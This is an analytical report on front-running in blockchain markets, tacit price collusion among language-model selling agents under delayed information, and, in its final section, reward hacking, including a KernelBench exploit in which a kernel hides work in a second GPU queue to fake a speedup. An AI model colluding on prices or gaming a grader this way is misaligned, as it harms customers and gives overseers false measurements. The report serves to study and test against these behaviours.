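The attacker's first purchase raised the price, the trader's order raised it further, and the attacker sold at the higher price. The difference between the attacker's two ETH amounts in the table is 0.054679 ETH, but the paper's text gives 0.054139 ETH and converts it to $128.34. The table's figure is more likely to be right. If 0.054139 ETH was worth $128.34, the attacker's 0.05274 ETH fee on the last trade was $125.03, which is more than the $124.03 the paper gives for all the attacker's costs. If 0.054679 ETH was worth $128.34, the fee was $123.79, which fits within that total. After costs, the attacker kept $4.32, having paid 96% of the gain to the block's builder as the fee on the last trade.

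Mizrach and Yoshida write that without the attack, the trader would have received 167.1 million RATO, almost 10 million more. They seem to have divided the trader's 0.83 ETH by the average price of the attacker's first purchase. That understates the harm, because the attacker's order was nearly twice as large and so pushed its own average price above what the trader would have paid by going first. Uniswap V2's formula, with its 0.3% fee, reproduces all three trades if the pool began with about 39 ETH and 8.19 billion RATO. If the trader had gone first in that pool, they would have received about 170.3 million RATO. By this calculation, the attack cost the trader 12.9 million RATO, or 7.6% of the order.

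Each of the three trades ran on the reserves left by the one before, so the contract always used current values. The trader, however, had based the decision on a price that was stale by the time the order ran. A guard that cancelled the order after any change in the pool would have prevented this loss, but it would also have cancelled the order whenever an honest customer traded first.

Sandwich attacks averaged more than 4,400 a day between October 2022 and September 2024. In October 2024 there were 124,946, which earned attackers an estimated net profit of $337,279, or $2.70 per attack. Mizrach and Yoshida put traders' losses that month far higher, at about $11.3 million, but this is a rough figure extrapolated from an estimate for 2020 to 2022. They also calculate that users would have had to pay nearly $7.2 million more in fees that month to guarantee places in the first quarter of each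 block. Since only a quarter of transactions can be there, this figure is better read as a sign of what position is worth than as a loss.

### Bidding for first place

Research on this market goes back to *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term MEV, then short for "miner extractable value". The paper studied bots that profit from price differences between exchanges. A smart contract can combine several trades in one transaction and cancel them all if any one fails, so a bot can buy at one price and sell at a higher one without the risk of completing only the purchase. The bots compete to have their transactions executed first, since the first takes the profit and the rest fail.

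They do so through what Daian and colleagues call a priority gas auction. One bot broadcasts its transaction with a gas price, and a rival sees it and broadcasts its own at a higher price. The first bot then reissues its transaction with the same serial number and an even higher price. Only one transaction with a given serial number can enter the ledger, and miners preferred the version that seemed to pay more.

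On 15 November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, apparently because of a typing error. Two bots competed to fill the offer, which was worth 0.79 ETH, or $267. One placed 42 bids in 13.4 seconds and the other placed 43 in 12.1 seconds. The winning bid went out after 4.95 seconds, by which time the price had risen from 25 to 134 gwei (billionths of an ETH) per unit of gas. The winner paid $5.13, so its profit was closer to $262, although the paper gives $267 as both revenue and profit. The loser's transaction also entered the block but failed, which cost the loser about $1.50.

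Both bots kept bidding for more than eight seconds after the winning bid, and their final offers reached thousands of gwei. If the winner's last bid had used as much gas as the winning transaction, it would have cost 0.87 ETH, more than the prize was worth. News of a new block takes time to spread, so the bots may have been competing for a prize that had already been taken.

Daian and colleagues put the total revenue from such opportunities at more than $6 million by 2019. This is a lower bound because they counted only a few exchanges and only transactions that left the bot with at least as much of every asset it traded. Most opportunities attracted a single bot. The winner kept a median of 65% of the revenue, and the bots may have kept their bids low by cooperating without coordination. In the 2025 sandwich, by contrast, the builder took nearly everything. When position is for sale, whoever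 controls the ordering can end up with much of the profit from front-running, so an assessor should identify them before looking for a front-runner.

### Keeping the transaction out of sight

The simplest defence is to send a transaction directly to a builder, or to a service that passes it on, without broadcasting it. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) found that 37% of users switched to such private channels within 60 days of their first public sandwich. The share was 54% among those hit seven times.

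Private channels do not stop every attack. Mancino and Rezzoli confirmed 2,932 sandwich attacks on private transactions in November and December 2024, which cost users $409,237 and earned attackers $293,786. The median loss was $27. One bot carried out about 65% of these attacks. Mancino and Rezzoli take this as a sign of possible compromise or collusion within the private channels, but they don't show how the bot learned of the orders.

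The researchers conclude that private submission gives no reliable protection, but their own counts suggest that it helps. They confirmed 117,581 public attacks over the same two months. Confirmed sandwich attacks hit about one public swap in 30, compared with about one private swap in 2,800. That gap of more than 90-fold probably overstates the protection, because professional bots make many of the private swaps and are harder to exploit. The gap is still about 17-fold using the data provider's labels, before the researchers applied their own checks.

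There is also some doubt about which transactions were private. Mancino and Rezzoli classify 32% of all transactions in November 2024 as private because their mempool records don't contain them. Mizrach and Yoshida, using different records, found 98% of October's transactions in the public pool. If Mancino and Rezzoli's records missed many broadcasts, some of the sandwiches classified as private were public.

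Rollups, which are separate chains that execute transactions cheaply and record the results on Ethereum, take privacy further. Most have a private pool, which a single operator, the sequencer, puts in order. In *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026) searched five rollups for sandwiches between January and September 2025. They found about 54,500 sets of trades that looked like sandwiches, but roughly 95% failed basic economic checks. In a real sandwich, the attacker's two trades should be about the same size and should grow with the victim's. Most of the sets didn't fit this pattern, and the median set lost between $0.44 and $2.23, depending on the rollup. They found no sustained sandwiching on any of the five.

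An attacker on a rollup can't see the victim's order and can't buy a guaranteed place on each side of it. Using assumed delays rather than observed attempts, Gogol and colleagues estimate that both of the attacker's trades would land in the right places only 5% to 20% of the time. They attribute the absence of attacks partly to the small size of the trades, and warn that sandwiching could return with larger trades, public pools of pending orders or auctions for order flow. The sequencer can still see every order, so users have to trust it not to exploit them.

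### Two chains without a common order

Each blockchain orders its own transactions, but there is no shared order across chains. The same token can therefore have different prices on two chains, and arbitrageurs profit by buying on one and selling on the other. Their trades are useful because they bring the prices back together. *Cross-Chain Arbitrage* (Öz, Mazorra and colleagues, 2025) found 242,535 such trades across nine chains between September 2023 and August 2024, worth $868.64 million in total.

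In about two thirds of these arbitrages, the arbitrageur already held funds on both chains, and the median settlement time was 9 seconds. In the rest, the arbitrageur moved assets between the two trades through a bridge, a service that locks a token on one chain and issues or releases its equivalent on the other. The median for these was 242 seconds, during which the price needed for the second trade may change.

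Öz and colleagues model part of the cost of waiting. Suppose the token sells for p times as much on the second chain, its value drifts at rate μ, and the bridge takes time Δ. The expected profit, per unit of the first pool's reserve, falls from

(√p - 1)²

to

(√p × e^(μΔ/2) - 1)²

when μ is negative. Over four minutes this effect is tiny. With a price gap of 1% and a token expected to lose half its value in a year, it cuts the profit by about 0.1%. The greater danger, which the formula leaves out, is that someone else closes the gap first. If rivals do so at random once a minute on average, the chance of losing the opportunity is 14% in 9 seconds and 98% in 242 seconds.

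Traders who can afford to keep money idle on several chains therefore have a speed advantage. The five largest addresses made more than half of the trades. In a multi-agent system with several data stores, an agent that holds budget or permissions in each one would have a similar advantage over an agent that must request a transfer first.

### AI agents as searchers and as targets

Language models are too slow to compete directly in these races. In *EVAGE*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead have AI agents write code for trading bots in advance. An agent that uses an exchange for other reasons can still become a target. *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, published in September 2026, considers agents as both competitors and targets, and its findings rest on very different kinds of evidence.

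Ye, Xu and Wu (2026) observed prices directly in 23,000 swaps between ETH and a dollar-backed currency on Ethereum and two rollups, Arbitrum and Base. In ten-second intervals, prices on Ethereum and Arbitrum differed by 0.044% on average, and those on Arbitrum and Base by 0.013%. On a $10,000 trade, 0.013% is $1.30, and they put the cost of the cheapest route at $0.70. They count 63% of the intervals between the two rollups as profitable at that size, but this leaves out competitors and the trade's own effect on the price. The Ethereum comparison rests on only 112 intervals from 28 minutes of trading. Two pools on Ethereum itself differed by slightly more, 0.049%, so some of the gap between Ethereum and Arbitrum may have nothing to do with crossing between chains.

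The argument that agents are exposed to front-running comes from a model in which an agent checks prices at fixed intervals, trades whenever the price gap passes a threshold, and always trades the same amount. The agent's history is public, so an observer can learn the rule and predict the next trade. Human traders are harder to predict because their timing and amounts vary. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, adds that agents built on similar AI models may behave alike, which would help an attacker use what it learned from one against others. Neither work measures how predictable deployed agents are.

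Ye and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. A scripted trader acted about every ten periods, and an attacker used its last 20 trades to predict the time and route of the next one. The researchers then added increasing amounts of noise to the trader's timing, trade size and route, with 30 trials at each level:

| Noise level | Route right | Time right | Time and route both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
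| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 96.1% | 88.0% |
| 0.4 | 83.5% | 64.0% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 68.3% | 42.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.8 | 52.5% | 31.6% | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 31.4% | 25.6% | 7.6% |

From these results they claim that moderate randomization (levels of 0.4 to 0.6) cuts exposure to MEV by more than half with only a modest loss of profit. At 0.4 the attacker's accuracy falls by only 46%, so the claim holds only towards the upper end of that range. The table also measures correct predictions rather than money. The simulated trader was a script that traded in a regular pattern, and the attacker used simple rules that a real attacker could improve on.

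A larger problem is that randomization protects an agent only until it broadcasts the trade. After that, an attacker who watches the public pool can read the order instead of predicting it. Random timing also does little to hide a bridge transfer already under way, since the transfer is visible on the first chain for several minutes before the funds arrive on the second.

*SoK* recommends other defences for agents that trade: private submission, auctions that return part of the MEV to the user, and tight slippage limits. These deal directly with the visible order. Tight limits are the easiest to add, but they make more trades fail when prices move for ordinary reasons.

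Most agents that pay on blockchains are probably not worth sandwiching yet. Ye and colleagues report that agents had made over 140 million payments by early 2026, totalling $43 million, or about 31 cents each on average. A plain payment also has no price for an attacker to move.

### Changing the rules of the market

Ordering transactions by arrival gives the advantage to whoever is fastest, though it sounds fairer than selling places in line. Stock exchanges mostly use arrival order for orders at the same price, with good reason, since the main market-making firms on the New York Stock Exchange paid more than $240 million in fines in 2004 for trading ahead of customers. But Mizrach and Yoshida note that firms then spent heavily on placing computers beside the exchanges and on microwave links between exchanges.

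A commit-reveal scheme makes speed less useful by hiding the order's contents. The trader publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that commits them to the order without revealing it. Once the fingerprint has its place in the sequence, the trader publishes the order, and the system checks that the two match before executing it. A front-runner who sees only the fingerprint doesn't know which asset to buy. Mancino and Rezzoli suggest such schemes as more durable protection than private channels, but don't test one.

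This protection lengthens the staleness window, because the trader has to send two messages and wait for at least one more block, which takes 12 seconds on Ethereum. A trader who dislikes the new price can decline to reveal the order, so these schemes usually need a deposit that the trader forfeits by not revealing. The fingerprint may also show who is trading and when, which might be enough to guess the rest if the agent's habits are as regular as those in the simulation.

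In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed another design, frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and executes them all at one price. Ethereum also collects transactions into blocks, but executes them one after another at changing prices, so a trader can still profit by going first. If the three RATO orders had cleared at a single price, the attacker would have gained nothing by buying and selling 319.5 million RATO.

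Batch auctions remove the reward for being early within a batch, but not the reward for getting into an earlier one. They also rely on the operator, who could add an order of its own if it can read the others before the batch closes. Sealing the orders until then would prevent this, but the operator could still drop everything from a particular sender. Setting one price is also harder when the goods differ, as jobs and repairs do.

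### Agents competing for jobs, compute or goods

A first-come, first-served task list or compute queue rewards speed even when agents can't see each other's claims. An agent that thinks longer before claiming a task will lose it to one that claims it first and thinks afterwards. That may be harmless when jobs are identical, but it is a poor way to match difficult jobs with capable agents.

The clearest measurement of an advantage from responding first comes from Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which AI assistants buy from AI-run restaurants and contractors. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports how often assistants accepted the first, second or third proposal they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first in 60% to 100% of cases, compared with the one in three expected if they had no preference.

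Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. Even 10-fold is too high for at least one of their cases, in which GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold difference. How much quality the assistants gave up is also unclear. The businesses were identical in a companion test of search results. If they were identical here too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer, and the result shows only that speed decides between equal offers.

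Another experiment in the same market suggests that accepting early proposals can hurt customers. When assistants received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that accepting early proposals was part of the reason, because a longer list includes more unsuitable businesses that may reply first. The extra text could also have confused the assistants, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

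The companion test helps identify the cause. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among the three positions in a list of search results, yet they strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive. They therefore seem to stop before the other offers come in. Newer evidence from *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) points the same way. Given hotel options side by side, 23 of 28 models responded to what was on offer. The other five, all small models, chose whichever hotel came first in 88% to 100% of tasks.

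A marketplace could therefore run a simple batch auction, holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together. For the five small models, it would also have to shuffle the list. No study here has compared the two arrangements with the same agents and offers of different quality, but the test would be easy to run. Training may also help. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a study of AI sellers, an untrained agent pursued the buyer who opened at $10.50 and ignored another who could have paid $40.11. After training, it tested all three buyers before choosing one. The opening bids differed in price, not speed, so the result shows only that training can weaken an attachment to early offers.

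Other markets allocate work by price. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), agents bid for the right to answer each request, and replying faster gives them no priority. Bidders have an incentive to misstate what a job is worth to them, so the job can go to the wrong agent. In simulations, the resulting losses were often much smaller than the theoretical worst case, especially when the agents had similar abilities.

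Agents may compete partly because they don't know what is still available. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated AI agents that choose freight carriers. Because the agents shared preferences, they all crowded onto one carrier from the first day. Telling them how much capacity each carrier had reduced this concentration and doubled the shippers' surplus, the benefit they kept after paying. For compute or any other limited resource, publishing current capacity is a simple measure to try before redesigning the queue, provided the published figure is up to date.

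## Checking whether delay makes collusion easier or harder

Publishing current capacity helps buyers' agents spread out, but current information can also help sellers keep prices high. Sellers who see each other's prices soon notice when one of them undercuts the others, and they can cut their own prices in response. Economists usually attribute tacit collusion, which means holding prices or bids away from the competitive level without an explicit agreement, to fear of this response. Delayed price information often makes collusion harder because an undercutting seller profits for longer before anyone reacts, but the effect can be negligible, and under some conditions delay helps colluders.

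### What a seller gains before anyone notices

Suppose two sellers face each other in the same market period after period. Each earns C per period while both keep their prices high. A seller that undercuts earns D per period until the other reacts, and each earns N per period once they compete. In the simplest punishment, called a grim trigger, a seller that discovers a price cut competes forever after.

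Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller gives to a profit one period later, compared with the same profit now. It is lower if the seller is impatient or if the market may close before the next period. Let L be the number of periods an undercutting seller enjoys before the other reacts. Colluding forever is then worth C / (1 - δ), and undercutting is worth

(D × (1 - δ^L) + N × δ^L) / (1 - δ)

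Collusion holds only if it is worth at least as much as undercutting, which simplifies to

δ^L ≥ (D - C) / (D - N)

With D = 15, C = 10 and N = 5, the right-hand side is 0.5, and the sellers need this much patience:

| Periods before the other seller reacts (L) | Lowest δ at which collusion holds |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.99 |

The table overstates the usual effect of delay, because δ depends on how long a period lasts. If periods are seconds long, even an impatient seller has a δ very close to 1, so the lag needs to be measured in clock time. If future profits lose value at a steady rate r, collusion with these profits is sustainable at any lag up to about 0.69/r. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that is almost seven years, so a few minutes of stale data would make no difference to two shops that expect to compete for years. If the market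 closes at a random moment, ten minutes from now on average, the limit is about seven minutes. An assessor should therefore compare the lag with how long the agents expect to keep dealing with each other.

### One fast observer can be enough

The condition above assumes that everyone learns of a cut equally late. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) examines what happens when some players learn sooner. In one example, three players each choose whether to cooperate. They earn 3 each if all cooperate and 1 each if none does. A lone defector earns 4, but if a second player also defects, the two defectors earn only 2 each.

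Suppose players 1 and 3 see each other's choices one period late, while player 2 sees both players' choices immediately. If player 1 defects, player 2 reacts in the next period and player 3 in the one after. Player 1 gains 1 in the period it defects, loses 1 in the next, and loses 2 in every period after that. The patience that cooperation requires rises from 0.33 without the delay to 0.41 with it. It never rises above 0.5, however late players 1 and 3 learn of each other's choices, because at that level of patience player 2's reaction alone is enough to deter defection.

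This limit holds only if at least one other player sees each player's choice immediately and a single player's reaction hurts the defector enough. Where both are true, slowing the price feed for most agents does little as long as one agent keeps a fast connection.

### Waiting before responding

Random delays create another problem because players no longer know what the others have seen. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, showed that sufficiently patient players can solve this by waiting for reports to arrive before responding to them. Suppose every report arrives within four periods. The players can treat periods 1, 6, 11 and so on as one game, periods 2, 7, 12 and so on as another, and so on for five games in total. By period 6, everyone has seen what happened in period 1, so each game works as if there were no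 delay.

The drawback of this arrangement is that five periods pass between one move in a game and the next. In general, if reports take at most K periods, a patience of δ has the effect of δ^(K+1). In the example with profits of 15, 10 and 5, a K of four gives the same required patience as L = 5, which is 0.87. The lag condition is therefore consistent with the theorem that patient enough players can still cooperate, and it gives the patience they need.

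Fudenberg and colleagues extend the result to delays with no upper limit and to reports that sometimes never arrive, but they need stronger assumptions. One version covers two players whose reports are almost free of errors. The other lets the players send each other messages at the end of each period. All versions assume that each report shows which period it refers to. Most logs and price feeds carry timestamps, so software agents would usually have this information.

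### When late information helps colluders

Signs of cheating can be unreliable. A seller whose sales drop may have lost them to a rival's secret discount, or may just have had a slow day. If every slow day sets off a price war, collusion won't last long even when nobody cheats.

Suppose profits are the same, δ is 0.99, and both sellers see a warning in 10% of periods when neither cheats and in 50% of periods when one does. If the first warning ends collusion for good, the sellers earn a discounted average of 5.46 per period, barely more than the 5 they would earn by competing. If warnings instead arrive in batches every five periods, and collusion ends only when a batch contains three or more, false alarms end collusion in 0.9% of batches and the average rises to 9.29. A single undercut brings in an extra 5 but costs the seller about 7.9 in expected future profit, so it doesn't pay.

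Sellers who get each warning immediately could also be more forgiving, for example by ending collusion after only one in 30 warnings, but this gets them to 8.75 at most, which is still less than with batches. If they used the five-period rule without the delay, a seller that had seen no warnings in the first four periods could safely undercut in the fifth. The delay prevents this because neither seller knows how many warnings the batch already contains. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce studied grouped signals in 1991. In their model, as Fudenberg and colleagues describe it, consecutive signals arrive together, so no player has private information.

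Delay can help colluders in this way if the signals are noisy and everyone receives them at the same time. If the signals are accurate, there are no false alarms to avoid, and the delay only gives a cheater more time. A dashboard that releases everyone's sales once a day could therefore make collusion easier in a market with erratic demand and harder in one with steady demand.

### Sellers that update at different speeds

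Delay can also come from how often a seller changes its price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Brown and MacKay as showing that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. A small example shows that prices can rise this way without any punishment.

Suppose two sellers have costs of $1 per unit, and each sells 10 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, each charges $4 and earns $18. If a slow seller sets its price first and a fast one always reacts before customers buy, the slow seller does best at $4.21 and the fast one at $4.05. The slow seller has less reason to cut its price because it knows the fast one will cut too. Both earn more ($18.08 for the slow seller and $18.65 for the fast one), and customers pay more, even though each seller is only maximising its own current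 profit.

Different speeds can also weaken collusion. A fast seller can undercut a slow one until the slow one's next update, and a grim trigger works only if it deters both sellers. So an assessor can't predict from a difference in speed alone whether prices will go up or down.

### Bots that may have taken turns

In Ethereum's priority gas auctions, bots outbid each other's fees for first place in a block. Each auction lasted only seconds, so small delays mattered. Daian and colleagues modelled two bots that cooperate by taking turns to bid. Each raises its own last bid by 12.5%, the smallest increase that the most common Ethereum software accepted, which keeps the winning fee low. If one bids too early or too high, the other immediately bids so much that neither can profit.

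The next block ended the auction at a random moment, after 15 seconds on average, so a bot that broke the pattern might win before its rival noticed. The chance of the auction ending within a delay of 0.1 seconds is 0.7%, and within three seconds it is 18%. Daian and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds between turns and a delay of 0.1 seconds. With those values, cooperating is more profitable in the model than breaking the pattern. With two seconds between turns and a delay of three seconds, breaking the pattern is more profitable, and cooperation breaks down from the start.

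The bots' behaviour is harder to interpret. Their typical raises moved over time towards 12.5% and 15%, and Daian and colleagues take this as a move towards cooperation, though they don't claim that the bots cooperated fully. However, a bot designed only to outbid its rival as cheaply as possible would also raise by the minimum, and the paper's own model of a competitive bidder does so whenever that is enough to take the lead. The bots also became faster and placed more bids per auction, whereas cooperating bots would benefit from placing fewer. A ruinous reply provoked by an unusually high raise would be stronger evidence of cooperation than the size of the raises is.

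Daian and colleagues also considered blocks that arrive at fixed times. Bots can then bid too late for anyone to respond, and each offers almost the whole prize. They expected this on blockchains with predictable block times, which Ethereum now has. The sandwich attack of 2025, in which the builder took 96% of the gain, fits that prediction. A fixed deadline therefore removes the threat of punishment within a single auction, but bidders who meet again can still punish each other in the next one.

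### Language models as sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI sellers collude and what hinders collusion. In most of its experiments, each seller was a copy of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that set a price each period for a product that cost $1. It saw up to 100 past periods of its own prices, sales and profits, its rival's past prices, and the plan it had written in the previous period. It did not see the formula that turned prices into sales. The prompt also gave it a discount factor, δ, of either 0.95 for a patient seller or 0 for one that should consider only current profit.

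Each setting had ten runs. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods. In this market, two competing sellers would each charge $1.47, and a monopolist would charge $1.92.

| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
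| Two patient, one without the rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |

In a typical run of the last setting, the seller without price data settled at $1.60 and didn't follow its rival's attempts to raise the price. The rival then settled at $1.55 and took more of the customers. Unequal access to data therefore removed about two thirds of the price increase.

Unequal data also lowered prices with GPT-5-mini, but by less, in five runs per setting. Two patient sellers priced 57% above the competitive level, and 42% above it when one lacked data on the other's prices. Two impatient sellers priced 29% below the competitive level, close to cost, so this model doesn't behave as the theory assumes.

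### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers and report that collusion failed to emerge with five. But they express every price increase relative to $1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. With more sellers, the competitive price is lower. Lee gives $1.33 for four sellers in the same market, and the same demand formula gives $1.37 for three and $1.31 for five. The corrected figures look quite different:

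| Sellers | Average price | Increase as reported | Increase over the right benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers reached $2.00, the full monopoly price for a market of their size. Four sellers raised prices by about the same percentage as two, although they stayed further below the monopoly price. The five sellers never met the convergence rule, and their $1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the last period of each run, but it is still well above the competitive price. Convergence took longer with more sellers, averaging 195 periods with two, 208 with three and 542 with four.

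Some other models colluded even with four sellers. Lee ran four-seller markets for 200 periods, 20 times for each combination of models, using the cheapest models from four companies with as little reasoning as possible. Lee measured collusion as the share of the profit gap between competition and monopoly that the sellers captured. All-Claude markets captured 79% and all-Gemini markets 72%, compared with 24% for DeepSeek. GPT markets scored -15% because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left.

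Mixing models had no consistent effect. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92%, more than markets using either model alone, while markets with one seller of each model captured only 2%. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a large DeepSeek model with a smaller one left prices 21% above the competitive level, almost as high as with two large ones. An assessor can't assume that agents from different suppliers won't collude.

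Prompt wording also affects collusion. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on two GPT-4 sellers with DeepSeek-V3.1 instead and found weaker collusion. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs when the prompt stressed long-run profit, and in 29% when it mentioned that lower prices increase sales.

The studies disagree about whether telling agents not to collude works. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, such an instruction lowered the prices set by patient GPT-5-mini sellers from $2.31 to $1.04. Garra found that a warning reduced prices but left some above the competitive level. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable improvement from a written ban in markets where the agents chose quantities instead of prices. In those markets, a system that monitored the agents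 and imposed penalties cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. These experiments differ in models, markets and wording, so it would be unwise to rely on an instruction without testing it in the system at hand.

### Do the sellers actually punish?

Delay weakens collusion only if the fear of a response is what keeps prices up. Lee measured how often a seller lowered its price in the period after a rival had newly undercut it by at least a cent:

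| Model | Periods 2 to 30 | Periods 31 to 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 51% | 22% |
| Claude | 54% | 18% |
| GPT | 23% | 30% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% |

Gemini and Claude sellers mostly stopped reacting to price cuts once the market had settled, yet prices stayed high. Some of the later cuts may have been too small to be worth responding to. But the pattern also fits sellers that find a high price early and keep it. Delaying information to such sellers would probably change little, because they rarely use it.

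In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less on average and earned more, and the Gemini sellers mostly let them. The Gemini sellers lost part of the profit, but prices in most markets remained well above the competitive level. Grim-trigger theory predicts a worse outcome, in which sellers who tolerate undercutting lose the high price altogether.

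### Missing prices and late prices

None of these experiments varied the delay itself while keeping everything else the same. Keppo and colleagues withheld the rival's prices from one seller throughout, which isn't the same as supplying them late. Their own theoretical model shows the difference. If a seller notices each undercut only with probability ρ, and never finds out about the ones it misses, collusion requires

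δ ≥ (D - C) / (D - C + ρ × (C - N))

With profits of 15, 10 and 5, this becomes 1 / (1 + ρ). If a seller notices only half of all cuts, the required patience rises from 0.50 to 0.67. If it notices none, no amount of patience is enough. When information is only late, sellers eventually notice every cut, so sufficiently patient sellers can always collude.

A seller that sees no prices can still learn something about its rival's price from its own sales. In Keppo and colleagues' market, a seller charging $1.80 loses about 31% of its sales if its rival cuts from $1.80 to $1.61, the most profitable undercut. The market has no random demand, so a seller that knew how its sales depended on prices would notice the cut immediately. The DeepSeek seller without price data apparently made little use of this information, but a capable agent could still detect undercutting in an experiment that delayed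 only the price feed.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of speed. In its main market, the cheaper seller gets every customer. When two AI sellers set prices every period from a full record of both sellers' prices, buyers kept 15% of the total benefit from trade. When the sellers revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods, prices fell close to the competitive level and buyers kept 95%. But the slower sellers also saw only summaries of past results, not their rival's prices, and gave probabilities for several prices instead of choosing one.

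Bichler and colleagues then changed some of these settings separately in a market with differentiated products. The choice between one price and several made no real difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price increase, as did replacing the full history with a summary. They report the 50-period interval only in combination with the other changes, so its own effect is unknown.

Their results also show that hiding prices does not always protect buyers. In one run, a seller that couldn't see prices faced one that could, and both updated every period. The first seller learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. It raised its price along with its rival's, staying just below it, and earned 71% of the profit late in the run. Prices cycled but averaged 0.26, compared with a competitive range that ended at about 0.11 and a maximum of 0.36. In Keppo and colleagues'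 experiment, the better-informed seller undercut the other. Since there was only one run of this kind, the contrast is mainly a reason to test both cases.

### What to compare

An assessor needs a competitive benchmark that matches the tested market's number of sellers and order of moves. A benchmark for the wrong number of sellers can hide most of a price increase, as the corrected figures for three to five sellers show. Order matters because a slow and a fast seller can both charge more than $4 in the earlier example without colluding. If the demand formula is unknown, as in most real systems, the assessor can estimate a benchmark by running the same agents with instructions to pursue only current profit. This can produce prices far below the true competitive level, as the GPT-5-mini result shows, so the assessor should also run simple pricing programs as a check.

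Profit alone is a poor measure of collusion. Lee's GPT markets earned less than competitive profits, which looks like fierce competition, but they charged $2.62, well above the monopoly price of $2.05. Averages can also conceal cycles like those Bichler and colleagues observed. Lee found in a pilot that ending runs as soon as prices settled would have missed later changes, and Keppo and colleagues ended their runs that way. With traditional learning algorithms, a short test can mistake slow learning for collusion, because prices can stay high while the algorithms are still learning. In Bichler and colleagues' market, groups of algorithms that learned only from their own results took a median of 600,000 periods to reach competitive prices.

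High prices don't show how the sellers sustain them, so the assessor should also force one seller to cut its price and watch how the others respond. Garra describes a regression that estimates how strongly a seller's price follows its rival's previous price. A positive result is consistent with sellers punishing price cuts, but ordinary competition produces one too, because lowering your own price is often the best response to a rival's cut. In Keppo and colleagues' market, a seller interested only in current profit would respond to a cut to $1.61 by charging about $1.53. A price below that, or one that stays low after the rival raises its price again, is better evidence of punishment.

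The same forced cut can then be repeated with different delays, keeping the agents, prompts and update intervals the same and delaying sales figures as much as prices. The lag condition predicts that collusion between two patient sellers at $1.80 in Keppo and colleagues' market can survive a delay of up to about 26 periods. If high prices fall at around that delay, fear of punishment was probably holding them up, and slower information is a possible remedy. If prices stay high even at 50 or 100 periods, the sellers aren't relying on a quick response, and a different remedy is needed, such as new sellers or penalties that make high prices unprofitable. A separate test should vary how often each seller can change its price, because a seller that learns of a cut immediately but has to wait to change its price can react just as late as one that learns of it late.

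## Checking whether agents can game a score through delayed or shared results

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting how the score is computed, without doing the intended task. Delays and shared state make this possible in two ways. First, a grader can measure an agent's work before the work is finished, or credit the agent with an older result it didn't produce. Second, a grader can accept a cheat and put it in a store that other agents read, so that it spreads before anyone corrects it.

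Nearly every case of either kind involves delay, but delay isn't always the cause. One test is whether the exploit would still work if the grader waited for everything to finish and every agent saw every change immediately. If it would, better synchronization won't fix it.

### A clock that stops too early

KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, has 250 tasks in which a model writes kernels, the low-level programs that run parallel calculations on a graphics processor (GPU). The grader runs each kernel and a reference program on the same inputs, checks that their answers match, and measures how much faster the kernel is.

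A program that controls a GPU places work in a queue and carries on without waiting for it to finish. KernelBench's grader timed a kernel by placing one marker in the main queue before the kernel's work and another after it, then measuring the time between them. But a kernel could place its work in a second queue, so the GPU passed both markers almost at once while the calculation was still running. The grader waited for all the queues before comparing answers, but only after recording the end time, so the kernel could still pass the correctness check with a falsely short time. If the reference implementation takes 4 milliseconds and the GPU passes the markers 0.02 milliseconds apart, the kernel appears 200 times as fast, whatever its real speed.

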